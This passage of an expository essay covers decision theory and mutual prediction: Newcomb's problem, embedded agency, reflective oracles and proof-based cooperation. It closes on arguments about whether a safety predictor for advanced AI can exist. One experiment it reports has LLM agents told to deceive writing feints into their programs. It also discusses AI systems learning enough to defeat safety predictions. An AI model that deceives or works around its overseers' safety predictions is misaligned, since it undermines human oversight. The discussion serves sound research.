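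In the first case, the predictor can search through proofs in Peano arithmetic for as long as it needs, while the agent can search only proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. The agent can't run the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor will expect one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. It then proves that one-boxing leads to a million dollars, finds no proof that anything pays more, and takes one box. The predictor foresees this and fills the box.

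The second case swaps the two kinds of search. The agent can now calculate everything the predictor does, so it treats the contents of the box as settled. Whether the box is full or empty, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor can prove that the agent will reason like this, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent in the second case has more computing power but weaker axioms, and it wins 999,000 dollars less. A commenter notes that this agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and that it may therefore be right to take both boxes. The examples show that a predictor can forecast a more powerful agent without running it step by step, if a short argument settles what the agent will do.

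### Dualistic and embedded agents

Standard theories of rational choice make it hard even to describe such cases, because they treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. To him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he looks for the presses that lead to the best result. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change.

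Alexei represents the dualistic model, in which an agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Demski and Garrabrant's formal example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment but can't itself be computed. Nothing in the game can scan Alexei's brain or run a copy of him, so a predictor inside the game could learn which button he will press only by studying the ones he has pressed before. Alexei can also hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself.

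Emmy, by contrast, is smaller than her world and made of the same kind of parts, so other things in it can examine her, copy her or resemble her. Newcomb's predictor is one of these things. Her choice is also a fact about the world, and she has no function into which she can put each possible action to compare the results.

If several forecasts about Emmy would come true once she heard them, a predictor can steer her by choosing which one to announce, as the newspaper could with its readers. With transparent boxes, a predictor can do the same to an agent that takes only the large box when it sees that box full and both boxes when it sees it empty, because either prediction would come true. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent chose this pattern of responses, and can choose one that suits it.

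Researchers have begun to formally model agents like Emmy. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the universe that the agent learns about generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent judges each action by what it should expect given that it takes that action, which is also how one-boxers reason.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can go wrong even without a predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, it has to choose between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and the rules of its world. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form

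"If I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars."

If the agent finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. If it finds none in the time available, it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the 5, although one would expect it to take the 10.

In logic, a statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Let S be the statement "If I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars."

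1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will eventually find a proof that makes the 5 look better, so it will take the 5.
2. It then gets 5 dollars, which makes the first half of S true. It doesn't take the 10, which makes the second half true as well. S is therefore true.
3. The agent's own axioms are strong enough to carry out steps 1 and 2. They therefore prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
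4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever axioms of this kind prove "if S has a proof, S is true", they also prove S itself.
5. So S does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

Without making any logical error, the agent proves that taking the larger bill would bring it nothing, so it takes the smaller one. The statement it proved is true only because it takes the smaller bill. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because a longer search is what lets the agent find the proof.

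Using probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the 10 can't calculate what to expect if it does, because the formula divides zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be unreasonable. Suppose a robot is sure to turn left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It may then expect turning right to be a disaster, because it would turn right only if it were broken.

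The agent can also try each action occasionally at random and learn from the results. This often works, but Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. An interviewer who is an excellent judge of character might not foresee one random theft, so stealing at random may be profitable even though the interviewer would probably reject a habitual thief.

Random experimentation can also mislead an agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent takes one box except in one game out of a hundred, when a random number that the predictor can't see makes it take both. The predictor expects one-boxing every time, so the agent gets $1,001,000 whenever it takes both. The agent concludes that two-boxing pays better and makes a habit of it. The predictor then expects two-boxing, so the agent gets only $1,000 per game.

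### Predicting one's own choice

These failures suggest that an agent shouldn't predict its own action while it is still deciding. Some philosophers had already argued that it can't rationally do so. Wolfgang Spohn proposed a version of this view in 1977, and *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people who are deliberating must regard each option as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that they shouldn't assign the options any probabilities, not even 50 per cent each.

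Levi supports the strong thesis with an argument about bets. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 dollars if she orders red. She can buy the ticket and then order red, so any price up to 10 dollars is acceptable. If the price she would pay measures how strongly she believes she will order red, she must be certain that she will. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer an option, so she has nothing left to decide.

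According to Levi, Rabinowicz objects in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) that her willingness to buy the ticket and order red doesn't show what the ticket alone is worth to her. Levi replies that a bet considered on its own belongs to a situation in which she isn't deliberating about the wine. But the price she would pay reflects her power to make the ticket win, and she would have that power however unsure she had been a moment earlier. The example therefore shows that bets are a poor measure of belief here. Levi himself says that assigning the probabilities is coherent but useless for deliberation.

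Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the strong thesis. The diner can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that she is more likely to order either than a shot of petrol. He also argues that a ban on having probabilities for one's own choices would spread to other beliefs. If the diner is sure that her twin will choose as she does, the ban would also prevent her from having a probability for the twin's choice.

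Newcomb's problem makes this objection precise. Let q be the player's probability that she will take one box, and suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about each choice. Her probability that the opaque box is full is then

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q.

If the agent thinks the box has a 50 per cent chance of being full, she is committed to q = 0.5. If she is not allowed to have a value for q, she is not allowed to have an opinion about whether somebody filled the box an hour ago, which is hard to accept.

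However, she doesn't need q to choose. Evidential decision theory uses only the probabilities conditional on each choice, and in causal decision theory two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars whatever the chance that the box is full. To this extent, Levi and Spohn are right that the probability plays no part in her choice.

The weak thesis is easier to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential decision theorist who is already certain she will take one box can't evaluate taking two, for the same reason that the agent above couldn't evaluate taking the 10. She therefore takes one box, and she would have taken two if she had been certain of that instead, regardless of what the boxes contain.

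Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, replies that Hájek refutes some arguments for the view but overlooks the best one. She describes the view as the claim that people deciding what to do can't rationally take account of evidence about what they are likely to do. If the diner has ordered red on 19 of her last 20 visits, somebody else has an excellent reason to expect red, but that record doesn't help her judge which wine would go better with the fish.

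*Does deliberation limit prediction?* defends a different claim, that complete information about a freely choosing agent isn't always enough to predict what the agent will do, even if the agent doesn't choose at random. This claim also covers predictions by other people. The philosopher James Joyce had argued that an agent's probabilities for its own actions are harmless, because they cancel out when it calculates which action is best. The essay argues that they can matter if the agent enjoys defying predictions, including its own. Such an agent might still be unable to defy itself, if it can't help predicting its action correctly between forming the intention and carrying it out.

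According to the essay, the limit arises when a prediction affects the choice it is about. A waiter who has served a diner for years can write "red" on his pad, out of her sight, while she is still reading the wine list, and he will usually be right.

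## How agents can predict other agents that predict them

The waiter can predict the diner partly because the diner isn't trying to predict him. Suppose instead that Ruth and Sam each choose between a café and a park by forecasting where the other will go. Ruth's forecast depends on what Sam will do, which depends on his forecast of Ruth, which depends on her forecast of him, and so on. If Ruth and Sam are computer programs and each runs the other to see what it does, they enter an infinite loop, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

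The regress doesn't prove that they can't both be right. Let a be Ruth's choice and b be Sam's, and let r and s be their response functions. If both forecasts are correct, then a = r(b) and b = s(a), so

a = r(s(a)).

They therefore need a fixed point of the two response functions combined. Whether there is one depends on what they want.

| Ruth wants to | Sam wants to | Outcomes in which both forecasts are right |
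|---|---|---|
| meet Sam | meet Ruth | both at the café, or both at the park |
| avoid Sam | avoid Ruth | one at the café, the other at the park |
| meet Sam | avoid Ruth | none |

When both want to avoid each other, the two reversals cancel out. A single reversal leaves no fixed point, as with the lamp box.

Game theory handles the last case with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If Ruth and Sam each toss a fair coin, neither can do better by switching. But Demski and Garrabrant note that this solution gives each player knowledge of how the others behave. It doesn't explain how the players could find this out for themselves.

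### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent can learn to predict other agents from experience. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict well. If the list includes the true hypothesis, a condition called a "grain of truth", the learner's forecasts become accurate.

Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 1/1,000 to a hypothesis that correctly predicts every move Sam makes. Then the probability she gives to his whole sequence of moves is at least 1/1,000. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities she gives to his individual moves. If she gave ten of those moves a probability of 50 per cent or less, the product would be at most 1/1,024, which is too low. So there can be at most nine such moves, however long they play.

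In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this kind of learning can lead to equilibrium. If players repeat a game forever, each has a grain of truth about the others, and each plays a best response to its own beliefs, their play comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a list of hypotheses that contains a grain of truth, because the other players are also learners, and their behaviour depends on their own lists.

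*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of two players who each have a grain of truth. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they repeat the game, and the list contains every policy of cooperating until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defecting from then on. It also contains the policy of never defecting first. A player who expects the other to follow a policy on this list should cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. That policy is also on the list, so if both players reason this way, each has considered the policy the other actually follows.

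The example fails if the list also includes "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, because the best response is then no longer on the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding the missing response doesn't solve the problem, because a longer list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best response, which may again be missing. The list must already be a fixed point, meaning that it contains the best responses to beliefs about the list itself.

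AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. It gives simpler environments more weight, updates the weights as it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It can learn to predict any opponent that is an ordinary program. But no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so even this very long list of environments leaves out any that contain another AIXI. When two AIXIs play each other, neither has a grain of truth, meaning that neither gives any weight to the environment it is actually in, so they aren't guaranteed to learn to predict each other. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, which can't be true of both agents when each is part of the other's environment.

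Several theorems show that a list with a grain of truth can't have certain desirable properties all at once. In a related result from 2001, Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young proved that in some games, rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning method they use.

The café and the park show how rationality can make it harder for agents to predict each other. Suppose Ruth, who wants to meet Sam, thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that he will go to the café. Her best response is to go to the café for certain, rather than 51 per cent of the time. Sam, who wants to avoid Ruth, also does best by picking one place for certain, unless he thinks she is equally likely to go to either. Such definite choices are easy to learn, but as soon as Sam has learned Ruth's, he goes to the other place. They could end this cycle by both tossing coins,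 but a player who thinks the chances are exactly equal has no reason to toss one, since going straight to either place is just as good.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wanted a theory in which players are an ordinary part of their environment. Diagonalisation is an obstacle to such a theory if the players and the environment are all ordinary programs. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) therefore introduces a hypothetical device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A halting oracle can't do this because of diagonalisation, but a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random.

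Each question names a program T, an input and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. (The programs may toss coins, and each outputs 0 or 1 if it outputs anything.) The oracle has to follow two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

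If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. Neither rule applies when the probability that T outputs 1 is exactly p, and this can also happen when T sometimes runs forever without an output.

A contrary program asks the oracle, "Do I output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2?" It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

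1. If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, so q = 1. But then 1 − q = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, so q = 0. But then 1 − q = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. The only possibility left is 1 − q = 1/2, so q = 1/2.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin toss. The toss is fair only because the threshold in the question is 1/2. If the program instead asked whether it outputs 1 with a probability greater than 0.7, the same reasoning would give 1 − q = 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

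The oracle's random answers fill in the kind of jump that left Bob, the rebellious test subject, without a fixed point. At exactly 1/2, the oracle can answer yes and no in any proportion, so the program's probability of outputting 1 can take any value between 0 and 1, including the one that makes the oracle's answer consistent.

The oracle still can't predict what the contrary program will do on a particular occasion, because the program does the opposite of every answer, and the correct probability is no more informative than a guess. The oracle can be very informative about a program that isn't contrary. One can ask about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions determine the probability of a 1 to within about a thousandth.

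### What it means to compute an oracle in the limit

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of provisional answers to each question that get closer and closer to the oracle's. (For a question that the oracle answers at random, the series approaches the odds of a yes.)

The program searches for a reflective oracle in stages. At stage k, it considers only the first k questions on a fixed list, rounds the probability of each answer to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs the questions are about for at most k steps. It can then check in finite time whether a proposed set of answers already breaks a rule, and it discards any set that does, along with every refinement of that set. Because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of refinements always survives, and the search eventually settles on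 one.

Nobody can tell from the provisional answers when they have become accurate. After a million stages, an answer may be nearly right, or it may be about to change completely. Limit computability therefore doesn't provide the forecast by a deadline that the predictor in the lamp box example needed.

No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. Suppose a deterministic program could compute the probability of each of the oracle's answers to within 1/3. Someone could then write a contrary program that computes the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether this same program outputs 1. The contrary program outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Because it is deterministic, the oracle must give a definite answer about it, so the true probability of a yes is either 0 or 1. An error of less than 1/3 can't move that probability across 1/2, so the program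 always does the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. A program that asks the oracle instead avoids this problem, because it receives only an answer drawn at random with those probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

A similar proof shows that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. Because the oracle can answer at random, its answers lack the information needed to tell whether a program halts.

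Reflective oracles solve the grain-of-truth problem. The list of all policies that a program with access to the oracle can follow includes every computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the list itself. Players who use this list as their set of hypotheses therefore give some probability to the policies the others actually follow.

That still doesn't ensure that they learn to play well. An agent that doesn't know the rules of its environment may believe that an untried action would do permanent damage, and so never find out that the action is safe. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, but they may try actions that do cause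 permanent damage.

The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown environments and left a gap in its treatment of Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues filled that gap in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) by proving that ordinary Bayesian players who know the game and repeat it forever also approach equilibrium. The players' moves can end up looking random even though their reasoning doesn't require them to randomise.

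### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that predicts others who are predicting it may also benefit from a model of itself. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a list of policies it might be following as well as a list of environments it might be in. AIXI plans its whole future, whereas Self-AIXI chooses the action that would be best now if it later behaved as its self-model predicts. Because it keeps choosing improved actions, its self-model learns to expect further improvements. Under certain assumptions, its behaviour approaches AIXI's.

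One of these assumptions, which Catt and colleagues did not prove, is that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, except that the agent is predicting itself instead of an opponent. Wyeth and colleagues solved it with reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently did the same.

Self-AIXI still models itself and its environment separately, so it can't represent a world in which one program generates both. A more direct approach is to treat the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence and look for programs that explain all of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

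Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail in a simple environment where each observation copies the agent's last action. AIXI learns this environment easily, because it takes its actions as given and judges hypotheses only by how well they predict observations. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions, so a hypothesis that predicts every observation perfectly can lose weight because it predicts actions badly. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's confidence that the next observation will match the action never settles near certainty, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct observations shrinks to zero.

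Normalising the predictor, which means rescaling its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1, fixes this. They can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs on joint AIXI's list stop or run forever without producing another symbol. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to seeing 1 and 0.2 to seeing 0, dividing both by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor eventually becomes nearly certain of the correct observation in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does. In the copying environment, the original predictor must therefore have kept giving weight to the possibility that no symbol would come at all, rather than to the wrong symbol. Whether normalisation also works when the environment involves chance is an open question, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

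Both results allow an adversary to choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's choices come from a process that isn't on its own list, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. But no program can compute the sequence of presses that causes the failure, and joint AIXI might never produce it. In the copying environment the observation is also the reward, so an agent seeking reward should press 1 every time, and joint AIXI can learn to predict an endless sequence of 1s. The theorem shows that joint AIXI's predictions can fail in the worst case, but leaves open whether it would behave badly if it chose its own actions.

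### Reflective universal inductors

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses one list of hypotheses for both actions and observations, and extends this approach to worlds that contain agents like the one doing the predicting. Its main tool is a reflective universal inductor, which predicts the next symbol in a sequence from the earlier ones by averaging the predictions of all programs of a certain kind. These programs can query the inductor, so its predictions depend on what the programs do, which depends on its predictions. The paper proves that at least one consistent set of predictions exists. As with a reflective oracle, a program can query whether a probability is greater than p, and the answer may be random when the probability equals p.

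One advantage of the inductor over a reflective oracle is that it leaves out the missing probability when a program runs forever without an output, whereas the oracle can assign that probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. However, the inductor requires all the agents to start with the same weights on their hypotheses. Before computing each symbol, a program must also fix how many times it will consult the inductor, so agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

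The paper also proposes new kinds of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player acted differently, the others would not change their actions. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent instead follows evidential decision theory, and its expectations match what happens. An embedded equilibrium adds the requirement that the agents share one account of how their choices vary together.

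These definitions allow two copies of an agent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper also shows how agents that don't know whether they are copies might come to cooperate. Suppose each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. The agents play many rounds, but each cares only about the current one. At first, each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is an exact copy and an 80 per cent chance that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool.

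With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the chance of facing a copy is above 50 per cent, so both agents start by defecting. But each round in which they do the same thing is evidence that they are copies. Suppose that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far with probability 0.2. The record then has a probability of 0.2 if the agents are copies, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if they aren't. The chance that they are copies is now

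(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.56,

so both start to cooperate, and each correctly expects the other to do so. If at least a quarter of the policies in the pool would always defect against a defector, the chance never rises above 50 per cent, and the agents defect forever.

Causal decision theorists would object that one agent's cooperation doesn't cause the other's, so each would earn more by defecting. This is the same dispute as the one over Newcomb's problem. A theory of mutual prediction doesn't settle it, because both sides can agree that the agents predict each other correctly.

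A more technical weakness is that subjective embedded equilibria rule out very little when the agents don't know how their environment rewards them. The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies can then be part of such an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, so it never tries one and never sees evidence against the belief.

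The paper acknowledges that its agents can't be computed, and that any practical version will probably lack a grain of truth. It also says that agents that share an oracle or inductor have a "precomputed consistency". A question may have several consistent answers, and the shared device already determines which one they all use. Two systems built separately by different companies don't share such a device, so they would need another way to settle on the same answer.

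### Programs that cooperate after proving that the other will

Two programs can predict each other without an oracle if each can read the other's code and reason about it instead of running it. In an open-source game, also called a program game, the players submit programs, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses an action.

Suppose that two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill. This may be surprising, since each program's choice depends on the other's and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

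1. Suppose that C has a proof. Then there is a proof that each program cooperates.
2. Each program finds the proof about the other and cooperates, so C is true.
3. The programs' axioms are strong enough to carry out steps 1 and 2. They therefore prove that if C has a proof, C is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, they also prove C.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

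The argument requires both programs to search for long enough, but they don't have to be copies, so two people can write them separately. By contrast, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself would defect if somebody changed a single comment in the other's code. The proof-searching programs are also hard to exploit. If one faces a program that always defects, it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, because sound axioms don't prove falsehoods, so it defects too.

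The programs succeed because neither is contrary. Suppose someone changes one of them to defect if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and to cooperate otherwise. This contrary program can never find such a proof. If it did, the other program would cooperate, which it does only after proving that the contrary program will cooperate. But the contrary program would then defect, so the axioms would have proved something false. The unchanged program may still be able to predict the contrary one, if it can search long enough to check that the contrary program's search fails.

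### Language models that read programs

Until recently, research on open-source games was almost entirely theoretical. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

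The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 87.6 per cent of the programs. The model might have recognised famous strategies by their names, so the researchers also removed the comments and replaced the class names, and its accuracy was 88.0 per cent. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy was still 84.2 per cent. Reasoning step by step helped the other models a great deal, with Mistral Small going from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. Programs that use random numbers were harder to predict.

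Prediction in this test goes in only one direction, since the programs never receive the models' forecasts. In a further experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code. Over ten rounds, the agents could revise their programs after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some agents had instructions to deceive when it helped, and only these agents wrote feints into their programs, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

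The experiment shows that agents can base their strategies on reading one another's code, but it doesn't measure how often both agents in a pair predict correctly. A program's code also gives a complete account of what it will do, whereas people rarely know that much about one another.

### Whether an intelligent system could run its own predictor

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, argue that nobody can predict a highly intelligent AI system with certainty. They are interested in predicting whether a system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes, such as humanity surviving, and they call any method for doing this a safety-prediction algorithm. Their argument has two premises:

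1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of deliberations that affect whether its behaviour is safe.

They conclude that no such algorithm exists.

They don't prove premise 1, but rely on its intuitive plausibility. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and they think a system can't know the outcome before it has weighed them. They accept that an outside observer who knew enough about somebody's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. But they think the calculation would take far more work than the choice itself, so the person couldn't use it to learn the outcome sooner.

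The recursion theorem partly supports them, since no fast shortcut to self-prediction works for every program, but some programs do have one. For example, a chess program might think for an hour about its move and then pass its choice through a filter that replaces any illegal move with a legal one. By reading its own code, the program can determine from the start that its move will be legal, though it can't yet determine which move it will make. Safety might be predictable in the same way. Premise 1 is plausible for predicting the full result of a deliberation, but the argument needs it to hold for predicting only whether the result is safe.

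Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive premise 2 from three further claims: that a safety-prediction algorithm would reveal to the system how the relevant deliberations will turn out, that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that the algorithm must be simpler than the system.

As they acknowledge, the claim about what the system would learn from the algorithm holds only if the prediction is certain. If the algorithm shows only that the system is very likely to be safe, the system can conclude only that its deliberation is very likely to end safely. This would produce a contradiction only if premise 1 were strengthened to rule out a system predicting itself even with high probability. They find this stronger premise implausible, since people make such predictions about themselves all the time. One of their examples is being fairly confident,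 without much thought, of not having ice cream for dinner. They conclude that their argument counts against provably safe AI but doesn't apply to merely probable predictions.

They also doubt probable predictions because they think a predictor should come with a proven limit on its error when the stakes are very high, and they know of no reliable method that provides one. Another doubt rests on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which they take to say that any good controller of a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for an intelligent AI would then be as complex as the AI and just as hard to trust. This seems too strong, because a model can leave out most of what it represents. For example, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room without modelling the furniture.

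Designers could try to make the second claim false by denying the system access to the algorithm, or to its own source code, which the algorithm needs as input. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc and say nobody knows how to build a system that learns flexibly but can never learn certain simple things.

That is a fair objection to a permanent restriction, but a predictor often needs much less. The forecaster with the locked letter only had to keep Jacob from working out the forecast before he voted. A system can be clever enough to run an algorithm and still lack the data or time. But a safety prediction is harder to protect than a forecast of a single vote because it may have to hold for years, during which the system could obtain the missing data.

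Running the algorithm is also harmless unless the system reacts against the result. If the system learns that it will act safely and still acts safely, the prediction is a fixed point. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim that the system would react against the result, but they object that it could cut its deliberation short, which they think conflicts with the nature of deliberation. However, a system that already knows its decision will be safe can still deliberate about which safe action to take, as the chess program does about its move.

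They defend the third claim by arguing that a predictor more complex than the system might itself be intelligent, and would then need a predictor of its own. They consider a "stupid but complex" predictor purely hypothetical. Testing a system on every possible input fits that description in principle, because it takes no intelligence, but it is far too slow. A system whose behaviour depends on only 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases. At a billion tests per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. The claim is therefore reasonable for practical methods, though not logically necessary.

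### The halting problem and AI safety

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a more rigorous argument, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise, that a general safety predictor can't exist. Such a predictor would be a single algorithm that determines, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. An AI could run another program on its input and start hurting people if that program halts. To decide whether this AI is safe, the predictor would have to decide whether the other program halts. It would therefore have to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

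The proof is correct, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think its main weakness is that it covers so much. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it always behaves like a calculator, since a program might do sums correctly until some other program halts. Engineers still build reliable calculators because they only need to check the one they are building. In a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues the same year, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden pointed out that the result doesn't apply to AI systems whose harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary programs on arbitrary inputs.

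Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the reply but think it leaves AI developers with a difficult task. A highly intelligent system can probably carry out any computation if it has somewhere to store data, and they cite a 2023 proof by Dale Schuurmans that language models with an external memory can do so. They conclude that developers who want strict proof of safety would have to build highly intelligent systems that can't run every program, and that nobody knows how to do this.

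Sevilla and Burden's reply requires less than that. A computer can run any program its users install and still prevent those programs from changing a particular file. An engineer who has checked the protection can predict that the file will stay the same without knowing whether any of the programs will halt. The prediction problem depends on whether the harmful action depends on the arbitrary computation, and a system's ability to run every program doesn't show whether it does.
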